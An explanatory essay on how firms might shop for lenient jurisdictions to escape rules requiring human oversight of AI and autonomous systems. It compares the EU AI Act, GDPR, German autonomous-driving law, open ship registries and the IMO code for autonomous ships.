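# Jurisdiction shopping and rules that require human control of AI

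## Rules that require human control, and what ties them to a place

A human-control rule legally requires a person to approve, supervise or be able to stop what an autonomous system does. The European Union has such rules in its laws on artificial intelligence and on personal data, and Germany has them in its road traffic law. The crew rules for merchant ships contain an older version. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which dates from January 2026, also calls for human oversight of "high-impact" systems, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026).

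Each of these rules belongs to a state or a group of states and applies only to people and machines with a defined link to that state or group. Lawyers call this link a connecting factor. It can be the market where a product is sold, the road a car drives on, a ship's registration, a company's place of incorporation, or an operator's location. Anyone who can change the link can change which law applies. Doing so to face lighter rules is called jurisdiction shopping. Human-control rules give firms an obvious reason to try it, because supervisors must be paid and machines run more slowly when they have to wait for approval.

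It is less obvious how easily a firm could do this. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 essay published by the United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that AI developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to laxer states. He compares them to merchants who dodged a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. The Völkerrechtsblog post, by a law student, adds that companies can settle in a permissive state and still reach strict markets through intermediaries. Neither text names a firm that has moved to escape a human-control rule, so the wording of the rules is a better place to start.

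### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human *in the loop* cannot act until a person approves. For example, an email assistant drafts a reply, but the user has to press send. A system with a human *on the loop* acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates on its own, and the driver can override it by pressing a pedal.

Keeping a human in the loop costs a firm much more than keeping one on the loop. An in-the-loop system can act only as fast as people approve its actions, while one person on the loop can watch many machines if they can still intervene in time. A firm therefore has more to gain from avoiding a duty of prior approval than a duty to keep someone on watch. Laws often combine the two duties.

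### Four kinds of human-control rule

**AI products.** Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or serves as a safety component in a medical device. The provider, roughly the firm that develops the system and markets it under its own name, must design it so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" (humans, as opposed to companies) while in use, according to the consolidated wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they rely too readily on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

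All of that is on-the-loop control, but Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system (the deployer) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

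Article 14 mostly sets requirements for the product. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign a trained person to oversee it. A law that copied only Article 14 would require a stop button without requiring deployers to assign anyone to use it.

These duties also do not apply yet, so nobody needs to go abroad to escape Article 14 before December 2027. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the uses listed in its Annex III, which include hiring, credit and policing. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that an amending law came into force on 27 July, six days before that date. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that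 legislators delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national bodies that have to supervise and assess were behind schedule.

**Automated decisions about people.** In its original wording, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must still provide "human intervention" afterwards if the person requests it, and let them contest the result.

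The GDPR covers organisations with an establishment in the Union, wherever their computers are, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there.

**Driving.** *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes the different duties that German road law sets for cars with and without a driver. At Level 3 of the industry's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5, drivers may turn away from the traffic but must take back control at once when the car signals them to, or when they should notice that the conditions for automated driving are no longer met. At Level 4 the car may have no driver. The law instead requires a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve driving manoeuvres.

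When a Level 4 car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it stops in the safest place it can find, switches on its hazard lights, and sends the supervisor data and a proposed manoeuvre. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre, but the car checks it and refuses if it would endanger anyone. If the radio link drops, the car brings itself to a stop. The supervisor has no duty to watch constantly between such events, according to slides from Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024); the system has to raise the alarm. This is an on-the-loop rule with an in-the-loop step for manoeuvres that need approval.

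The word "natural" prevents a company from serving as technical supervisor. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom asked for a definition that would allow companies as well as human beings to fill the role.

The German rules apply to a driverless car because it drives on German roads. The car may operate only in an area that the competent German authority has approved, even if it has an operating permit from a state with looser rules. Under Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that governs these permits, an operating permit from another state in the EU or the wider European Economic Area counts only if it rests on an equivalent standard of testing, and the German motor authority decides whether it does.

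In remote driving, a person outside the car steers it over a data link. Germany's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, allows this on public roads only if the remote driver and the remote-driving equipment are physically in Germany. The driver must also be an employee of the vehicle's keeper, be at least 21 years old, and have held a European licence for three years. The ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 and runs for five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. Its location requirement does not apply to technical supervisors, whose separate rules it leaves unchanged.

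**Ships.** The oldest of the four does not mention automation. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, governments undertake, "each for its national ships", to ensure that ships are "sufficiently and efficiently manned". The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea adds that every ship must be "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications. Both duties fall on the flag state, the state in which the ship is registered, and an owner can change the flag state by registering the ship elsewhere.

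### What changes when one element moves

None of the four rules above is tied to the place of incorporation, but rules on who may run a company are. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006, for example, requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, meaning a human being. Parliament did not write this as an AI rule, but the table includes it. The table treats each tie separately.

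| Rule | What ties it to the state | What changes if that element alone moves abroad |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The Union market, or use of the output in the Union | The duty ends, and so does the European business. Moving only the provider's head office changes nothing. |
| GDPR, Article 22 | An establishment in the Union, or people there whom the firm serves or monitors | Closing the establishment changes little while the firm still serves or monitors people in the Union. |
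| German technical supervisor | The road the car drives on | German law stops at the border and the next state's road law begins. |
| German remote driving | The road, plus the location of the remote driver and equipment | If the driver moves abroad, driving the car remotely in Germany becomes unlawful. |
| Ship manning | The register | The new flag state sets and enforces the crewing duty. Ship, route and cargo can stay as they were. |
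| Human director | Place of incorporation | Another state's company law decides who may manage the company. Customers and product can stay as they were. |

Ships and companies can change the law that governs them by filing paperwork, without changing how they do business. A firm, however, can escape the AI Act only by giving up its European customers, and German road law only by no longer operating on German roads. The remote-driving ordinance permits remote driving only if the driver is in Germany, so a driver who leaves the country loses the permission rather than escaping the rule.

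### How the AI Act reaches foreign firms

Article 2 of the AI Act sets out who must comply. As given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, it covers three groups relevant here: providers that put systems on the Union market, wherever they are based; deployers in the Union; and providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

The rule on foreign output exists because software can affect people at a distance. The European Commission's *Recital 22*, part of the Act's preamble, describes the case that worried the legislators. A firm in the Union hires a contractor abroad, who runs a high-risk system on data lawfully sent out of the Union and sends back only the results. Nobody has sold or used the system in Europe, but its decisions affect people there. The recital states that the rule's aim is "to prevent the circumvention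 of this Regulation".

Recital 22, however, refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", while Article 2 has only "used". *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), an article in the journal *Data Protection Ireland*, noted this difference when the recital was still numbered 11. For example, a Brazilian company might license a tool for ranking job applicants to a local client, which then forwards the rankings to its office in Paris. The Brazilian provider falls under the Act if the test is "used", but probably not if the test is "intended", unless it had the Paris office in mind. A recital can guide a court's reading of an article but cannot override it, so the argument for "used" is stronger. Anyone drafting a similar clause has to choose between "intended", which encourages firms to disclaim any intent, and "used", which covers firms that had no means of knowing where their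 output went.

Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act is no help in the talks on autonomous weapons. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. For AI in products listed in Section B of Annex I, which include motor vehicles, civil aircraft and marine equipment, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union says the separate laws on those products will include matching requirements "in due course". For now, human control of a car or a ship in Europe depends on road law and maritime law.

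### Three acts that often pass for one

A firm engages in jurisdiction shopping when it picks a lenient state. Some states sell that leniency by offering a register or a company form with few conditions and collecting the fees, as the open ship registries do. A state that declines to join a treaty may be neither shopping nor selling leniency. It may have no foreign customers and strict laws at home, and may want to keep a weapon or an industry to itself. Staying out is lawful because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it.

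Shopping for a lenient jurisdiction, selling leniency and holding out of a treaty call for different answers. A drafter can counter a firm that shops by choosing a connecting factor that the firm cannot move without losing what it wants, as Article 2 does with the European market. Other states can refuse to honour the certificates of a state that sells leniency unless the standard behind them is equivalent, as Germany does with foreign car permits. Neither measure does much about what a holdout state does on its own territory, where other states can use only persuasion and the terms on which they admit its ships and products. The acts can also enable one another, since a firm can shop only where some state offers leniency, and a state can offer it by staying out of a treaty or by joining and not enforcing it.

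Avoidance, which lawfully escapes a rule's purpose, also differs from evasion, which breaks the rule. A rough test is whether the scheme would still work if fully disclosed. An owner who moves a ship to a register with lighter crewing duties can do so openly, so this is avoidance. A company that steers cars in Hamburg from a control room abroad, while telling the authorities that the room is in Germany, is engaged in evasion because its scheme depends on nobody finding out. A firm that withdraws its hiring software from Europe altogether is doing neither, since the software is no longer used on the people whom the Act protects.

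Lawmakers and courts can move the line between avoiding a rule and breaking it. If Article 2 covered only firms and products inside the Union, the contractor in *Recital 22* would be a clear case of avoidance. Under the output clause, that contractor will be in breach once the duties apply if it runs the system without the required oversight. The Court of Justice of the European Union moved the line in a similar way for the GDPR in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated credit scores and banks made the lending decisions, so one could argue that nobody had taken a "solely" automated decision. The court held that producing the score was itself such a decision where the lender draws strongly on it, and gave the risk of circumvention as a reason.

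Closing a gap in this way leaves the regulator to deal with evasion by firms that still don't comply. Redrafting the rule can remedy avoidance, but stopping evasion requires detecting it and having the power to act against a firm that may have no office, staff or assets within reach.

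## What open ship registries show about choosing a lenient flag

Shipowners have been choosing the law that governs their ships for about a century, and most do it openly. An open registry accepts foreign-owned ships with few conditions, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience. About 22% of the world's shipping capacity sailed under a foreign flag in 1970, and the share has since passed 70%, according to SafeSeas' *Flags of convenience*. So many owners have moved that researchers can check whether lenient flags attract worse ships and whether strict states relax their rules to compete.

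### How a ship gets a nationality

Under Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each state sets its own conditions for granting ships its nationality. States normally grant it to merchant ships by registering them under domestic law.

*M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999), a judgment of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, describes how one tanker changed flags. A Cypriot company owned the *Saiga*, a Scottish firm managed it, a Swiss firm chartered it and the crew was Ukrainian. The ship had flown the Maltese flag. To register it in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state, the owner had to show that the previous register had closed the ship's entry. Applicants also had to pay a year's fee.

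Saint Vincent registered the ship provisionally on 12 March 1997. The provisional certificate was due to expire on 12 September, and the permanent one followed on 28 November. The ship's stern was marked with Kingstown, Saint Vincent's capital, as the port of registry. A company formed in Saint Vincent represented the owner there. Saint Vincent told the court that it had authorised classification societies to survey the ship at least once a year. Classification societies are private bodies that inspect ships for a fee, and they are called recognised organisations when they inspect and certify ships on a flag state's behalf.

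### What the owner buys

Under Article 92, a ship may sail under only one flag, and on the high seas only that state has jurisdiction over it, except where treaties provide otherwise. Article 94 requires the flag state to control the ship in "administrative, technical and social matters". This includes the crewing duty described earlier and a duty to follow generally accepted international standards, so a flag state cannot lawfully write whatever safety rules it likes.

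A shipowner who chooses a flag also chooses a tax regime, a labour law, a set of safety rules and an authority to enforce them. Port and coastal states apply some of their own rules to visiting ships, but only the flag state's law applies to the ship wherever it sails.

The owner also gets a state that can sue on the ship's behalf. Guinea arrested the *Saiga* in October 1997 after it sold fuel to fishing boats off the Guinean coast, and Saint Vincent, the ship's flag state, took Guinea to the tribunal. Guinea objected that Saint Vincent could not claim for people who were not its nationals. The judges disagreed and treated the ship, everything on it and everyone involved in its operation as one unit linked to the flag state, regardless of the people's nationality.

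### Why other states can rarely refuse a flag

Article 91 contains one apparent limit: "There must exist a genuine link between the State and the ship." It doesn't define the link or specify what happens if there is none.

Guinea tried to use this gap by arguing that a state cannot carry out a flag state's duties unless it has jurisdiction over the ship's owner or operator. It said Saint Vincent had no such jurisdiction, so there was no genuine link and Guinea did not have to recognise the flag.

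The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this, mainly because of how governments had drafted the rule. In 1956 the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that prepares treaties, had proposed that a genuine link must exist "for purposes of recognition" of a ship's nationality by other states. The governments that adopted the Convention on the High Seas in 1958 left those words out but kept the requirement of a link, and added that the flag state must exercise effective control. The 1982 convention put the link requirement in Article 91 and the control requirement in Article 94.

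Under Article 94, a state with "clear grounds" to believe that a flag state is not controlling a ship may also report the facts to that flag state, which must investigate and, "if appropriate", fix the problem. The judges found nothing in the article that allows the complaining state to disregard the flag. They concluded that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties better, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. They added that Guinea had in any case failed to prove that the link was missing.

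The ruling changed the link from a condition of registration into a duty that begins after registration. The tribunal followed it in 2014, when Guinea-Bissau objected that neither the owner nor the crew of a Panamanian-flagged tanker, the *Virginia G*, came from Panama. The issue comes up often. Judge Treves, writing while he sat on the tribunal, counted all but two of the cases it had decided as involving ships that had changed flag and had modest connections with the new one.

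The weak point in the ship registration rules is that complaints go to the state that registered the ship and collects its fees, and that state decides whether any action is appropriate. A requirement for a "genuine" or "substantial" connection between an AI system and the state that licenses it would fail in the same way unless drafters defined the connection and let other states act when it was missing.

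Governments tried to define the link for ships in the United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships (1986), which recalls the genuine-link requirement in its preamble and requires national participation in ships. A flag state could meet the participation requirement through either ownership or crewing, and the convention did not specify how much national ownership was "sufficient". The convention has never entered into force because it never gained the required 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage. The states with the most tonnage included the open registries, whose business the convention would have restricted.

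UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, reports that the Legal Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, is now preparing guidelines on ship registration, partly to deal with fraudulent registers. It says the guidelines will not be mandatory.

*Flags of Convenience*, a 1978 article in the McGill Law Journal, argued that the tie between owner and flag mattered much less than making every ship meet minimum standards, with international sanctions for those that did not. Port inspections, covered in a later section, came closer to that approach.

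### How the trade in flags grew

Panama's register began attracting foreign owners in the 1920s. In 1922 the owners of two American passenger liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, registered them there to avoid Prohibition's ban on serving alcohol.

Liberia followed in 1948 with a maritime law that American businessmen had helped to design, among them Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state. A private company ran the register from New York, and private management is still usual among the largest open registers. A US company, the Liberian International Ship and Corporate Registry, administers Liberia's register under the oversight of a government authority, as allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026) explains. Another company, International Registries, runs the register of the Marshall Islands. A state does not need a large civil service to enter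 this business. It does not even need a coast, since landlocked Mongolia has a register.

On 1 January 2026 the three largest registers had a combined carrying capacity of 1.115 billion deadweight tons, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). The shares below are each register's part of the world total of 2.53 billion tons, which Schuler's *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (2026) reports from UNCTAD's latest annual review. The last column gives allAfrica's figures for the change in gross tonnage, a measure of ship size, from the end of 2025 to 1 September 2026.

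| Register | Million deadweight tons | Share of world fleet | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 17.7% | +8.7% |
| Panama | 350 | 13.8% | −15% |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 12.6% | +8.7% |

Most ships in open registries have owners based in other countries. Greek companies control the largest fleet, followed by Chinese and Japanese companies. The ten largest open registries together hold 55% of world tonnage, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, published by ISL, a shipping research institute in Bremen.

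Panama's losses in 2026 show how fast owners can leave. The year before, Panama had stopped accepting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old, to distance its flag from sanctioned ships. Then it removed operators linked to the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison from two ports on the Panama Canal, and Chinese authorities began to examine Panamanian-flagged ships more closely. Some Chinese leasing companies would finance new ships only if the owners left the flag. About 34 million gross tons left the register in eight months. The owners left because changing flags was easier than putting up with the trouble theirs caused in Chinese ports and with lenders, not because they wanted laxer rules.

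### Why owners choose an open registry

SafeSeas reproduces a 1970 British government report's list of six features of a flag of convenience. The state lets foreigners own the ships and crew them freely. Registration is easy, and taxes on shipping income are low or absent. The state is small enough that modest charges on a large tonnage make a real difference to its income. It has neither the power nor the administration to enforce rules on the ships, and no wish to control them.

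Any open registry, even a well-run one, lets shipowners pay low tax and hire cheap foreign crews. Many registries do charge a yearly fee that works much like a tax on tonnage (Alderton and Winchester, 2002, *Flag states and safety*). But owners get lax safety enforcement and secrecy only where the registry is careless or complicit.

Most owners who use the largest register, Liberia's, probably choose it for tax, crew costs and quick service rather than lax safety. The average Liberian-flagged ship is 12.6 years old, against 19.5 for Panama, and Liberia has attracted 28% of the world's new tonnage over the past two years. The owner of a new ship built to current standards gains little from lax inspections.

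Secrecy matters a great deal to a smaller group. Watterson, Osborne and Grant (2020) found in *Open registries as an enabler of maritime sanctions evasion* that ships evading sanctions mostly fly the flags of open registries, which generally lack adequate means of detecting them. Secrecy also hinders investigations after accidents. When the Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* sank off France in 1999, investigators could not trace its owner, who eventually came forward, according to *Flag State Performance* by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a union body that campaigns against flags of convenience.

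Respectable ship registers help owners cut crew costs, but they try to avoid registering ships with safety defects. The wages of people who supervise AI are more like crew costs than safety defects, so a drafter should not assume that only disreputable states would offer lenient human-control rules.

### What casualty and labour records show

Alderton and Winchester tested whether flags of convenience, defined as any flag on the ITF's list, have worse accident records. They used 3,194 serious and minor casualties to cargo-carrying ships from the Lloyd's database for 1997 to 1999. For each of the 179 flag states, 58 of which had no casualties, they divided each year's casualties by the number of ships in the state's non-fishing fleet, then averaged the three yearly rates. They then compared the flags in groups.

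Flags of convenience did worse overall than national registers. They also did worse than second registers, which maritime states open alongside their main ones with lighter conditions, but that gap was not statistically significant, probably because the group of second registers was small. Flags of convenience also differed considerably from one another. Alderton and Winchester separated ten established ones, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, from 17 newer ones, such as Belize, Cambodia and Vanuatu. They concluded that the newer, faster-growing registers were the most likely to have inferior records. The established registers were trying to tighten their requirements, while the newer ones seemed to advertise that they had few.

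The study supports a link between lax flags and accidents, but it cannot show whether lax registers let good ships deteriorate or owners of bad ships seek out lax registers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same ships before and after a change of flag. A casualty rate per ship also does not account for age, type or route. The figures are more than 25 years old, and several of the registers have changed since.

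Evidence on labour is more limited. SafeSeas connects open registries with unsafe working conditions and with the abandonment of seafarers, in which an owner stops paying a crew and leaves them aboard, but it gives no rates for comparing flags. Winchester and Alderton's later Flag State Audit grew out of an ITF-sponsored project on the regulatory regimes of 37 flag states. It measured each state's capacity to regulate, rather than how crews fared on its ships, and gave the treatment of seafarers the same weight as technical and administrative matters. In a statement from the Seafarers International Research Centre at Cardiff University, Winchester concluded that effective regulation loses out to profit in the market for flags.

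Crew numbers are the closest thing in these records to a measure of human control, and they are not always lower under more lenient flags. Among tankers of 1,000 to 9,999 gross tons, those on open registries had larger average crews than those on second registers. Cheap labour may be the reason, since an owner who pays low wages saves less by cutting jobs. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about a technology that replaces the crew.

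### A race to the bottom, or to the middle

The race-to-the-bottom argument starts from the premise that shipowners can easily change flags. A register that cuts its requirements gains ships and fees, and other registers must follow or lose customers. Owners who stay under strict flags face competitors with lower costs, so they press their governments for relief. This continues until every state enforces about as little as the laxest one.

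In *Flagging Standards*, DeSombre (2006) examined how states set environmental, safety and labour standards and how shipowners chose flags, and found that competition did not push standards to the lowest level. Lower standards save an owner money only if the ship can still trade. Port inspections, union action against ships with poor labour conditions, and restrictions on goods from ships that break international agreements all made it harder for low-standard ships to do business. Open registries raised their standards in response, while traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat by creating second registers. DeSombre describes the result as competition for the middle ground.

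The large registers have continued to improve. Lloyd's List's *Flags of Deceit could take shipping back to the bad old days* dates the start of their rehabilitation to the 1990s. In January 2026 the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, published scores for flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and ratified conventions. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest open registries (Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, the Bahamas and Malta, which was the *Erika*'s flag state) each had at most one potential negative mark. Shipowners have an interest in making the registers they use look good, but the port inspection results used in the scores come from public authorities.

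A clean inspection record has become a selling point for ship registries. In The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026), an industry executive says that good standing with port inspectors makes a flag attractive to owners, charterers, banks and insurers. The article also reports that the tonnage of a smaller register, the Cook Islands, grew by about 140% in 2024, partly because ships evading sanctions on Iranian oil had joined. The register has since tightened its checks and expelled ships.

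The race to the bottom persisted in only part of the market. Established registers raised their standards because their customers need ports, loans and insurance, but new registers can still make money from the ships that the established ones turn away. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, similarly concludes that states run open registers mainly for income. Some states limit this pursuit of income because they are willing to follow international standards, and others only because of the cost of trade sanctions.

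This reply to the race-to-the-bottom argument applies only in part to human-control rules. Ship registers had common conventions to meet, and inspectors in foreign ports could check whether a ship met them. Where states have not agreed on a minimum level of human control, or nobody outside the licensing state can check it, a lenient state has no comparable reason to improve. Even if standards converge in the middle, that is still lower than where the strictest states began. A state with demanding human-control rules should expect its own firms to ask for the equivalent of a second register.

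### Four questions to ask of any register

A drafter can put the same questions to a ship register, a company register or a list of approved AI systems.

The *Saiga*'s owner needed a local company to represent it in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but the ship needed no other connection to the country. A local representative is of little use unless authorities can fine it or obtain records from it. The rule on who may join should also require the name of the person who ultimately controls the applicant, since the *Erika*'s register could not supply one.

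Saint Vincent relied on classification societies to survey its ships. Delegating surveys lets a small state supervise a fleet that never visits it, but the owner usually pays the surveyor and can often choose among several. A treaty that permits delegation therefore needs to provide for oversight of the surveyors.

Under the law of the sea, only the flag state can strike a ship from its register, and other states can do little more than complain. Governments with large markets have sometimes put pressure on an entire register. Cambodia closed its register to foreign ships after pressure from the European Union, and Tonga tightened its rules after pressure from the United States. Global Financial Integrity reports that in May 2025 the US Federal Maritime Commission opened an investigation into open registries under a law that allows it to charge foreign ships up to $1 million a voyage. These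 remedies are slow and political, and they work only if the ships need the complaining state's market.

Liberia expects about $30 million in maritime revenue in 2026, according to an estimate cited by allAfrica, which is less than $5,000 for each of its 6,167 ships. The total matters to Liberia's budget, but the fee per ship is so small for the owner of a large tanker that they can treat the choice of flag as almost free. Fees also affect how willing a register is to expel ships. Liberia loses little income by striking off one bad ship, while keeping it might damage the flag's record and drive better customers away. A new register that depends on ships that other flags have refused would lose most of its business if it applied the same standard.

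## Whether a lenient flag could free ships from human control

A ship register can relax a requirement for human control only where its own state sets that requirement, as flag states do for crewing. Self-steering ships are therefore the most direct test of whether a lenient flag could loosen human control of a machine. Under current law, a flag state must require every ship to have a master, but it has much freedom to decide where the master works and how many ships one master oversees.

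### Degrees of autonomy

For a review of its treaties that ended in 2021, the IMO sorted autonomous ships into four degrees.

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seafarers, with help from automated systems | Yes |
| 2 | People elsewhere, by remote control | Yes |
| 3 | People elsewhere, by remote control | No |
| 4 | The ship's own system | Not specified |

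*Law Enforcement in Autonomous Shipping* (Stępień and Rivera León, 2025) points out that the scale mixes two questions: who makes the decisions and whether anyone is aboard. A fully crewed ship can steer itself, and people in an office can manually steer a ship with no one aboard. A ship can also switch between these arrangements during a voyage.

According to *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* (Halog and Margat, 2025), the IMO assumes that every autonomous ship, even one at the fourth degree, stays in contact with a remote operations centre. People at the centre supervise the ship from a distance and can take control of it.

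### Why the law expects people on board

The governments that wrote the existing safety conventions assumed that every ship would carry a minimum crew. The law of the sea requires a master and officers but doesn't specify where they must be, because its drafters had no reason to.

The crew also matters to enforcement. A coast guard that wants to stop a ship gives the order to someone on the bridge, and an inspector who comes aboard talks to the master. If a ship leaks oil, the people on board can start to contain it. Stępień and Rivera León call this a presumption of physicality, and argue that maritime enforcement has always depended on it. An owner who takes the crew off a ship saves their wages but also removes the people through whom states other than the flag state enforce their orders.

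### The IMO code for autonomous ships

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. Until the mandatory version is in force, a flag state can ignore the code, though it remains bound by the safety conventions and the law of the sea.

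The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* calls for a human master in every mode of operation. The master is responsible for the ship at all times and must have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is, even if the only others are two mechanics. Command can pass between masters during a voyage, but only one can hold it at a time, and the new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

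Most of the code's human-control rules are on-the-loop rules. Crew and remote operators should be able to interpret what the system is doing, check its decisions and override it. The override for the navigation system has to be simple, immediate and independent of that system. Only one step is in-the-loop, which is that the navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or a change to one, until the master has approved it.

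For each ship it operates, a remote operations centre needs a separate certificate from the flag state or a recognised organisation. Surveyors should test the centre and its connection to the ship before certifying it, at regular intervals afterwards, and after major changes, which can include a software update that might affect security or stability. These certificates lapse if the ship changes flag, and the new flag state should issue new ones only when it is "fully satisfied" that the ship complies. That clause is aimed at owners who might change flag to escape conditions, but the new flag state decides for itself whether it is satisfied.

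The code leaves the flag state considerable discretion elsewhere. It applies only where the flag state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. The flag state may also accept a different approval process and waive whole chapters of the technical part. The chapter on manning sets no limit on how many ships one person may supervise, so a register could allow one master for twenty ships and still report that every ship had a human master. A centre that runs several ships does need a manning document for each and an overall staffing plan, which every flag state involved has to approve. If registers ever compete over human control at sea, they will probably compete over the number of ships each person may supervise, because it determines the wage bill.

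### Which registers have accepted autonomous ships

The UK register added its first unmanned vessel, the C-Worker 7, in November 2017 (UK Ship Register, 2017). The boat is designed for surveying and subsea work and can operate with or without people aboard. Britain has since written rules for such vessels. The Defence Maritime Regulator's *Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* lists a workboat code that covers uncrewed vessels and a guidance note on certifying innovative technology.

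The builder of the Mayflower Autonomous Ship, designed to cross the Atlantic with no human input, praised the British maritime agency for "providing a flexible framework to get to sea" (Cyprus Shipping News, *UK Ship Register supporting the ships of the future*, 2020). This shows that developers value flexible regulators. But the builder was a British firm dealing with its own regulator, which is not jurisdiction shopping.

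Panama has advertised for autonomous ships more openly than any other open registry. In a paid article in the Greek shipping magazine Naftika Chronika, its register says it is ready to take them "regardless of the degree of human intervention involved". It cites trials by two Panamanian-flagged ships, the Japanese-operated car carrier *Iris Leader* in 2019 and later the *SM Jeju LNG 2*, a Korean ship that supplies fuel to other vessels. But the register also says that autonomous navigation is "not intended to replace the human element", and the article doesn't include any crewing terms, so it is hard to know what a shipowner who took up the offer would get.

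The Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Index Marine Guidelines* (2026) lists nothing on autonomous ships, but the register also issues rules in a separate series of notices. Russia has reported to the IMO on autonomous ships flying its flag, and Japan is running trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres.

None of these cases is evidence that an owner chose a flag to have less human control. Stępień and Rivera León predict that an "autonomous flag of convenience" will probably emerge, but they don't name a ship or register that fits the description. Owners may have had little to gain so far, since a flag that doesn't require a crew saves no money for an owner who still has to pay one. Few ships sail without a crew, and IACS (2026), the association of the main classification societies, describes long-voyage trials on a large commercial ship in which the crew supervised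 the system.

Open registries have also helped write the IMO code. An official from the Marshall Islands chaired the group that prepared the draft between sessions. The Cook Islands complained that the draft paid too little attention to the human element, and asked what would happen to seafarers who lost their jobs. Registries that planned to sell their flags to crewless ships would have little reason to raise these concerns, though a speech at the IMO is weak evidence of a registry's plans.

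### One voyage, four states

Suppose a cargo ship with nobody on board flies the flag of state A, which has decided to apply the IMO code. Its master and the other operators work in a remote operations centre in state B. A company in state C maintains the navigation software, and the ship is heading to a port in state D.

| Stage | Who can insist on a human | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A, as a condition of its flag | A, by refusing or withdrawing certificates |
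| Supervision from the centre | A, through the centre's certificate; B, through its own law | B, which can enter the centre and punish its staff; A only if B agrees |
| Software maintenance | A, by certifying only software that it can audit; C, if its law covers the product | C against the company; A only against the ship |
| High seas | A | A, but it needs B's help to reach the master |
| Passage through D's waters | A; D only within narrow limits | D, if the ship threatens its peace, good order or security |
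| D's port | D, as a condition of entry | D, by refusing entry or holding the ship |

Now suppose the centre in B cuts its night shift, leaving one operator to watch twelve ships. A's manning document allows only three ships per operator.

A has the clearest right to object, but it may never find out. Its inspectors need B's permission to enter the building, because a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927. The problem is smaller for a conventional ship run by a foreign company, since the people who steer it are on board and under the flag state's jurisdiction.

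Halog and Margat go further and argue that the law of the sea gives A no jurisdiction over the centre at all. The part of the convention on flag states covers the sea, not land. An office is not a ship, and in their view the people who work there are not a crew. They acknowledge that most scholars disagree, because remote operators do a crew's work. The *Saiga* tribunal's idea of a ship and its people as one unit also supports the majority view, although the judges were not thinking of an office abroad. The dispute makes little practical difference for the night shift, because even if A's law applies in the centre, only B can enforce it there.

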